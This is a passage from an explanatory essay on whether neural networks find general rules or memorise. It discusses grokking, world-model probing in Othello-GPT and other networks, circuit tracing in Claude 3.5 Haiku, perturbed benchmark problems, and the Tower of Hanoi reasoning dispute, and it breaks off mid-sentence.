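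### The method the network learned

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network never adds the angles directly. Its embeddings hold the sine and cosine of each angle, and the later layers combine them using

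cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The output layer then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one hour. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, where the angle w(a + b − c) is zero or a whole number of turns.

| Possible answer c | 9 + 5 − c | Angle | Score |
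|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 390° | 0.87 |
| 2 | 12 | 360° | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 330° | 0.87 |
| 5 | 9 | 270° | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 180° | −1 |

With 113 hours, a single wave of this kind barely separates neighbouring answers: the right answer scores 1 and an answer one hour off scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five waves, in which one hour turns the angle by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a circle. If the five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer one hour off scores about −2. Other wrong answers can score well on some waves, but only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

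To test whether the network uses the waves they had found in it, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its calculation. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the loss much higher. Removing everything except these five waves reduced the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

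This is unusually complete evidence that a network trained only to fit examples found a general method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in another network, an image generator that learned to add. But training doesn't always produce this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

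### What drives the switch

Nanda's network lost its stored answers mainly because of weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. The five waves solve the task with smaller weights than storing thousands of answers requires, so weight decay can remove the stored answers while the loss stays low.

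The switch was less sudden than it looks from the test scores. Nanda and colleagues removed the five waves from the output at different times during training and measured the loss on the training sums. Up to about pass 1,400, the network fitted the sums without using the waves. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss without the waves rose, so the network was relying on them more, even though its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. After that, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss dropped.

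In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual units as a network learned to add on a 23-hour clock. Each unit starts with a random mixture of waves that grow at different rates. The wave that starts strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights comes to dominate, and weight decay removes the rest. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but the errors of many units largely cancel, much as in a majority vote.

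In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the loss, training with very weak weight decay has two phases. The network quickly reaches weights that fit the data, then drifts slowly among equally good fits towards smaller weights. Halving the decay doubles the time until the drift begins. Researchers have often observed that smaller weights give better answers on new cases, but the proof doesn't show this.

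Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power's million-step run used none. But Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found one reason for such differences. Without weight decay, a network sometimes begins to generalise and then stops abruptly, because rounding errors turn the gradients for many examples to exactly zero.

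A flat training loss is also a poor sign that learning has finished. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks to do sums on a 31-hour clock. While the training loss varied by less than 8% and every training answer stayed correct, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. A new output layer, fitted to the same hidden units using only the training sums, reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did, so the hidden units could support correct answers before the network produced them.

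Adding data speeds up generalisation far more than enlarging the network does. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found across 384 configurations that doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the number of units in each layer made it come only 1.2 times sooner. With enough data, the delay between memorising and generalising disappears, and Nanda's networks learned the training sums and the unseen ones at the same time. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. The delay therefore depends on the settings, and a network can find a rule without it.

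Networks sometimes memorise their training examples without finding the rule. Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which is as exact a rule as addition. Even with 95% of the table as training data, the network only memorised those examples within the training steps allowed.

### What "only interpolates" could mean

Marcus's charge that neural networks only interpolate depends on what counts as interpolation. Under one exact definition, a network interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If each input consists of two numbers, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the plotted examples. Freeborn recounts an argument by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) that when inputs have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside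 the hull.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 3,000 independent features. For any one feature, the chance that a new example is higher or lower than all the others is 2/1,001. The chance that this happens for at least one feature is

1 − (1 − 2/1,001)^3,000 ≈ 0.998

and a single such feature puts the new example outside the hull. By this definition, nearly every success of deep learning is extrapolation.

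Real features, however, depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, so photographs occupy a tiny and much simpler part of the space of possible images. According to Freeborn, Chollet replies that networks interpolate within that part. This claim is closer to what critics mean, but it is hard to check because nobody has an independent way to tell where that part ends.

Whether a test needs interpolation or extrapolation can also depend on how engineers encode the input. In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, the network received numbers in binary, and 15 was outside the hull because no training example ended in 1. As an ordinary number, 15 lies between 14 and 16, so a correct answer would seem to need only interpolation.

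It is more useful to ask whether a new case recombines parts that all occurred in training or requires the network to apply a rule beyond the range on which it learned it, such as to longer numbers. The clock experiments test recombination, because each of the 113 numbers appeared in many training sums and only the pairs were new. The network would have no trained embedding for a 114th number. These experiments show that networks do more than match a new case to similar stored ones, but they don't show that a network can apply a rule beyond its training range.

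### New commands and longer numbers

Networks have often failed on inputs outside the range of their training data, and sometimes on new combinations of familiar parts. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used a test called SCAN, in which recurrent networks learn to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while "walk" and "run" appeared in every combination, the networks almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice". They also failed on most commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training.

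Later work fixed much of this. Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a transformer made almost no errors on the new "jump" commands after training on many small tasks in which word meanings kept changing. It still failed on longer sequences. Denny Zhou and colleagues had already solved the length problem in *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022) by showing a language model how to split a long command into short ones. The model's accuracy was above 99%, compared with 16% when it only wrote out its reasoning.

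A standard transformer that has learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits usually fails on much longer ones, partly because training never adjusted the vectors for the later positions. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a vector for its place within its number. During training, they started the count at a random point so that the vectors for high positions were adjusted too. With this change, models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

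The successful methods all turn a case outside the training range into a recombination of familiar steps. People do much the same when they add two 100-digit numbers on paper by repeating a step they learned on short ones. A critic can fairly reply that people designed the position vectors and wrote the prompt in these experiments. Neural networks can therefore overcome these failures with human help, but they don't reliably find the repeatable step by themselves.

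### From small networks to large ones

Large models both memorise and generalise. Freeborn cites attacks that extracted passages of training text word for word from language models, but notes that such passages are very rare in what the models write. Their rarity doesn't show how often the rest of the output comes from an exact rule, because a model can also rely on many heuristics that each work for some cases.

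The clock network is a poor guide to how often networks find rules rather than memorise examples, because researchers chose a task with one short rule and could check every possible input. Even so, decoding the network took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. The strong version of the range claim is false, since networks can find exact rules and apply them to cases that weren't in their training data. How often large models do so is an open question, and a high test score isn't enough to settle it if memorisation or heuristics could have produced the same score.

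## Whether models contain a model of the world

Researchers test the claim that models hold only surface associations by looking inside the network for a world model. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which the network can use for prediction. Some networks have one, while others predict almost perfectly without a coherent model of what they predict.

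### Reading a network and editing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read one fact from these numbers. Suppose a network predicts moves in a board game, and researchers want to know whether it keeps track of square C4. They run it on thousands of games, record its activations and train a probe to predict from them whether C4 is empty or holds a black or white piece. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain that information.

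This test is easy to pass, because a powerful probe might work out the square itself from a record of the moves. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes, such as linear ones, which only compute weighted sums, and by checking how well the same probe does on a network with random weights. Even when a simple probe succeeds, the network may not use the information, just as you can tell how hard a laptop is working from its fan noise although its programs don't use the noise.

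An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers change the activations so that the probe reads C4 as white instead of black, then run the remaining layers and check the output. If the predicted moves become the right ones for a board with a white disc on C4, the later layers must be using those numbers as a record of the square. This applies Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing to the network itself, because researchers change the activations instead of only reading them with a probe.

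### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token such as C4. The network received no information about the rules or the board, including which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without games that began with one of the four opening moves did almost as well on games it had never seen.

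A probe with one hidden layer could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change one square in each of 1,000 positions, and compared the network's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged.

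They repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the errors fell to 0.06 per position. No game in the training data led to such a board, so the network can't have chosen its moves by recalling similar positions. This is strong evidence against both the content claim and the strict form of the range claim, at least for this network.

Linear probes had failed to find the board, with errors on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, while the network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. With discs labelled by owner in this way, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares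 right, and adding a fixed vector to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board doesn't fully explain its moves. Late in the game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so it probably has shortcuts for nearly full boards. Editing the internal board still changed its moves in such positions.

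The result holds for more than one model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But Othello, with 64 squares and a few exact rules, is far simpler than most of what people write about.

### Good directions from an impossible map

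Making legal moves in a game can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game like Connect Four on a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

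They propose testing coherence instead. If two sequences lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different situations, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other.

To try this, they trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The start and end points came from real taxi rides, and software filled in the turns. One transformer learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and a third from random walks. All three nearly always chose a legal next turn. On new pairs of start and end points, 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

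| Training routes | Intersections a linear probe identified | Same continuations after two routes to one place (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers created detours by replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn that always left a valid route to the destination. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Although a probe could determine the taxi's location from that network's activations nine times out of ten, the network couldn't reliably find its way from an unexpected place.

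Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the networks' directions implied. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors in otherwise correct directions don't explain these faults. Still, the random-walk network handled detours best, so a network with an incoherent map can be useful away from familiar routes.

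Varied training data made a large difference in Othello too. A network trained on random games still played almost perfectly when forced to change moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest paths cover only a small share of the possible situations, so a network can predict them well without distinguishing the others. Ordinary text is probably more like the shortest paths, since people seldom write down what follows from actions nobody would take. Reinforcement learning may help because it makes a model deal with the results of its own mistakes.

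Older language models had similar gaps. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on this second test.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new ones almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

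F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already calculated forces to predict positions should have needed few examples. Instead, its forces were poor even for our own solar system. When software searched for a formula that matched its predictions, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance at all.

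This shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, but the test was also hard. Kepler predicted orbits without any notion of gravitational force, and the network didn't need one either. The force also depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit when the sun is much heavier, so the positions contained little information about that mass.

The way positions were encoded also caused trouble. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals are next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding a little random noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors.

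What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they received. When they received 100, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The reverse was true when they received only the last two. Two positions give a planet's place and velocity, which is all that Newton's method needs.

The networks given more of the past made more accurate long-range predictions, so fitting ellipses was a good solution to their task. Liu and colleagues argue that only the Newtonian solution would work under very different conditions, which is plausible, but they call it speculation. They also used probes but no interventions, so they showed that the networks contained these quantities, but not that the networks used them.

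### From Dallas to Austin

A language model is harder to examine, partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this by building a replacement model. They trained a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's feed-forward layers, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the features inactive at any moment. Many features then respond to one recognisable thing, such as text about Texas, and researchers can trace how features raise or lower one another's activity in producing an answer. The replacement may work differently from the original, so the researchers check their findings by intervening in the original model.

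Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. A shortcut also led directly from Dallas to Austin.

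The interventions confirmed that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, which the question doesn't mention, and replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of another state changes the answer to that state's capital. A memorised answer to the whole question wouldn't depend on an intermediate state in this way. The experiment doesn't show that the model has a map of the United States, and a critic could fairly describe the result as two associations in a row, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin.

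In another example, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and the model had to name one more symptom to check for. It named disturbed vision. Lindsey and colleagues found active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When they suppressed these features, the model named loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. The model had inferred a likely cause from its effects and used it to choose the symptom.

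### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to find its own way to add without writing anything down. The model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

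The feature for numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The model used the same small table of digits for a citation, where the need for addition was only implied.

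Other language models also do arithmetic with many partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found units that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit. No single unit gives the right answer, but together they account for most of the models' accuracy. By contrast, the small network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock used a single exact method.

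Such a collection of heuristics can be reliable within its range but fail on larger problems. A sum's rough size and last digit are enough to add two-digit numbers, but they don't determine the middle digits of an eight-digit sum. For that, a model needs more heuristics, or it can write out the steps and add one column at a time.

### What these methods miss

Circuit tracing explains only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words.

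The replacement model is also approximate. On a test set that left out the easiest predictions, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement for a smaller language model chose the same next token as the original half the time. For a particular prompt, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret it. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

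Researchers also decide what to look for. Li and colleagues missed Othello-GPT's board with linear probes because they looked for black and white discs, and Liu and colleagues could find forces only because they already knew Newton's law. In circuit tracing, people label the features and group them. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a mechanism exists, but a failed search is weak evidence that there is none. Neither result shows how often a model uses such a mechanism.

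### When a set of heuristics is a world model

A network can build a world model out of heuristics. One unit in Othello-GPT marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Together, the heuristics produce an accurate representation of the board, which the network uses to choose its moves. Vafa and colleagues mention research that describes the network's whole method as a "bag of heuristics". A paper street map also consists of many separate facts, and it works as a map because they fit together and can be used to plan any journey.

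What counts as a world model is partly a matter of definition. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has settled on a modest definition: a network has a world model if its internal representation is enough to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By that standard, the taxi network that learned from shortest paths comes close, although it got lost after small detours. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also requires that the representation contribute to the model's predictions.

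That requirement matters for large models because they can build a representation without using it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations*, a language model has to infer from its prompt how a set of points is connected, then do a different task on the same layout. According to the title, solved examples in the prompt get models to use what they have inferred. If so, a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a world model.

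A network may also use its world model for one task but not another. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned Othello and trained them briefly on new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should have given the same answer whenever different games led to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, no better than a transformer that had never trained on Othello. Networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. They kept enough information about the board for the task they had learned, which fits what Freeborn calls fractured understanding.

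*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a representation, which organises observations into usable variables, from a causal model, which also specifies what would happen if someone changed one of those variables. A network can have a representation without a causal model. The taxi network, for example, had a usable representation of the taxi's location but no model of where an unplanned turn would take it.

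To tell a world model from a loose set of heuristics, researchers could edit one item in the network's internal state and check every answer that should depend on it, including answers in newly learned tasks. If the network has a world model, those answers should change together. If it has separate heuristics that each process the input differently, only some of them will change. Researchers should also bring the network to the same situation by different routes and compare what it does next.

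Othello-GPT passes the editing test for legal moves, which refutes the claim that networks hold only surface associations. The swap from Texas to California in Haiku tested one item with one question. A fuller test would repeat the swap with questions about the state's neighbours, largest city and time zone, and count how many answers become correct for California.

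## What happens when familiar problems are altered

Few outsiders can edit the internal activity of a leading commercial model, but anyone can change a question and check whether the answer changes as it should. A model that answers by matching a question to one it has seen before is likely to keep giving the old answer when a small change makes a different one correct. It is also likely to go wrong sometimes after a change that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as a new name or an irrelevant detail.

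Altered questions also help with contamination, which means that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. A high score may then reflect memory. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), describes a possible case. The models they compared did worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. The 2024 problems had had more time to get into training data.

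### Image classifiers and their shortcuts

Researchers first used such tests on image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call an input designed to mislead a network an adversarial example.

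Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because a network adds up many values. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every value with a positive weight by 0.007 and lowering every other value by the same amount changes the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03.

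Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose it 22% of the time. Classifiers whose training pictures mostly showed cows in pastures tended to miss cows on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues later named the general problem shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on data from the same source as its training data but isn't the rule its makers intended.

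Some of these weaknesses have been reduced. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random styles raised its share of shape choices to 81%, and a much larger Google network reached 87% in 2023. The preference for texture therefore came from the data and training, not from a fixed property of neural networks. Engineers have had much less success against adversarial examples.

### Facts learned in one direction

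In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly gave Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not give Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on invented facts that always put a person's name before a description. When they prompted it with the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

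The training method explains this. Training on a sentence that gives the son's name first makes the model more likely to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's. To learn that, the model needs other text with the names in that order. Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the failure is in how they store facts.

The asymmetry persisted after GPT-4. In tests that Shen Nie and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4o gave the next line of a well-known Chinese poem about 83% of the time and the previous line about 34% of the time. People also have trouble recalling poems backward, though they probably have less trouble reversing facts about who is whose mother. Also in 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues improved performance on reversed facts by having a model write out what its training documents implied and adding the results to the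 training data.

### Five small kiwis

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers they could vary. They also added irrelevant statements. In one altered problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185.

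New names and numbers made little difference to the best models. GPT-4o scored about 95% with or without them. Some weaker models lost a few points, but a model that can solve 80% of such problems will often score between 72% and 88% on a particular set of 100, so small drops are weak evidence of a real effect. The irrelevant statements had a much larger effect. They reduced GPT-4o's score to 63%, and even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 77%.

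School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is a good heuristic. Children learn it too. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils worked out an age from those numbers.

Irrelevant text could still distract the reasoning models of 2025. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) found that adding unrelated remarks, such as a fact about how much cats sleep, to mathematics problems roughly tripled DeepSeek-R1's error rate, though the rate was low to begin with. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the altered problems may simply be harder, but the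 researchers also saw models use the old method without checking whether it still applied.

### A bag you can see through

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children can keep track of what other people think. In one version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands beliefs expects that person to think there is chocolate inside.

GPT-4 did well on many such tests, but critics objected that the tests were probably in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann describe two attempts to avoid this problem. In Michal Kosinski's study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another team wrote a wider set of tests from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

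In one common test of reasoning about false beliefs, a person reads the label "chocolate" on an opaque bag that actually contains popcorn. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and would have no false belief, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. The model may have been matching a remembered problem, but Pi and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025. They found that many of the errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that the person could see what was inside. They argue that the models could represent beliefs but failed to work out what the person would see.

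But the hint also draws attention to the one detail that differs from the familiar story, so it could help a model that had been relying on the familiar version. The finding shows that the model can give the right answer, but it doesn't fully explain the original mistake.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most public dispute about altered problems concerned larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle from the Tufts robot experiment. Discs move one at a time between three pegs, and a larger one may never sit on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

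M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The same method works for any number of discs, so Shojaee and colleagues could make the puzzle longer without changing the type of problem.

The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight discs and in none with nine.

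Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The models did much worse on River Crossing, a puzzle about getting actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, success depended more on familiarity than on the length of the solution, as the range claim predicts.

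In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the results as support for his long-standing argument that neural networks break down outside their training distribution. He noted that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, and called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote".

### Which objections hold

Many people who disagreed with Apple's paper shared *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Lawsen (2025) produced with Claude Opus doing most of the writing. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that it was a joke filled with errors. Marcus emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But as Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *Bluesky Thread*, the joke paper still contained a valid objection.

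Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at those versions as a failure. They have since removed them. The models' failures with three pairs still count, because that version has a solution.

The objection about output limits holds only for the largest towers. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 2,600 tokens for 8 discs, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. The models' limit is 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that models sometimes end their answers early. That doesn't explain the failures with 8 discs, where the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50.

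Lawsen also asked models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and in a few trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they can state the general method, though they may have recalled it, since such programs are common on the web. Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting a model use code is like letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without tools when even ordinary chatbots have them. Both positions are reasonable, because the test without tools is about what the network can do by itself, while the distance claim is about AI systems, which include their tools.

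A further objection is that small errors add up over a long solution, as in LeCun's formula for long answers. Here is what happens to a solver that knows the method perfectly but slips on one move in 200:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the method. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching, even though they give the same formula.

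Occasional slips don't fully explain the failures, however. Claude often failed before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with ten. A fixed error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both puzzles, so the larger puzzle must have made each move less reliable. Shojaee and colleagues also had R1 always pick its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight discs. Unlucky random draws were therefore not the main cause, though a model can still miscalculate without them.

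*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such a mistake. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves with seven discs and then placed disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is not allowed. It continued from this position and reported after 63 moves that the puzzle was finished. Seven discs need 127 moves, while 63 is enough for six.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made separate calls to a language model for each move, so that each call dealt with one position instead of thousands of earlier moves. For each move, they collected answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. They threw out badly formatted answers, because formatting errors often accompany reasoning errors.

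If an answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability

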